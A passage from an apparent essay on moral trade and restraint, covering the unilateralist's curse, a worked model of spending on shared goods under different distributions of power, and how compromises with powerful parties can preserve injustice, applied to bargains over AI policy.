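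Restraint can make sense even among people with the same values. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, because the action needs only one person who overestimates its benefits. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

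Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, the historical record doesn't support it. A general habit of conformity would also deter people who act alone for good reasons, such as an employee who reveals that her company has hidden a failed safety test. The principle is more convincing for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The principle gives a developer reason to hold back even if no rival can offer anything in return.

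### Spreading power and preserving injustice

If trade restrains people only while others have power, it matters how widely power is spread. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that when only a few people hold power, their bargains are less likely to include the right moral view. Forethought's work on moral public goods adds that sharing power among more people can increase the gains from trade.

In its example, people can spend money on their own comfort, on personal projects that nobody else values, or on shared goods that everyone values slightly. Each person's score is

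√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what they spend on comfort, *y* is what they spend on personal projects, and *g* is what everyone together spends on shared goods. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who controls the money | Comfort | Personal projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost all of it | $0 |
| 10 billion people who act separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
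| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on a personal project adds 0.025 to its owner's score. If all 10 billion people agree to move a dollar each into shared goods, the $10 billion adds 0.05 to everyone's score. With fewer than 5 billion people, the agreement would not be worth making. Spreading power is therefore not enough unless people can also coordinate, and Forethought warns against dividing the world among millions of independent governments. The result also depends on the scoring formula, and under some other formulas, spreading resources more widely reduces spending on shared goods.

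A compromise between those who hold power can also preserve an injustice. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who believes that Black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik says that a compromise with Joe would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because opponents of slavery have nearly all the power. That outcome depends on when the bargaining takes place, since the same method gave slaveholders a great deal in 1787.

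Moorhouse and MacAskill credit much past moral progress to mistreated groups that campaigned for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. A group that had limited its demands in proportion to its power at the time might have settled for very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention victims that can't campaign at all, such as the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day and digital minds that developers could design never to complain. Vinding recommends cooperation but warns that it can become too accommodating, and doesn't want people to stop defending victims of extreme suffering.

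The ethics camp could fairly raise the same objection to a bargain over AI. If it agreed to stop campaigning against biased software in return for the concessions its present votes and money could secure, it might give up its means of winning more later. The danger is smaller when a deal expires and leaves people free to protest and persuade in the meantime, as a three-year law would. It is greatest for an agreement about who controls the first superintelligence, since the groups it left out might never get another chance to bargain.
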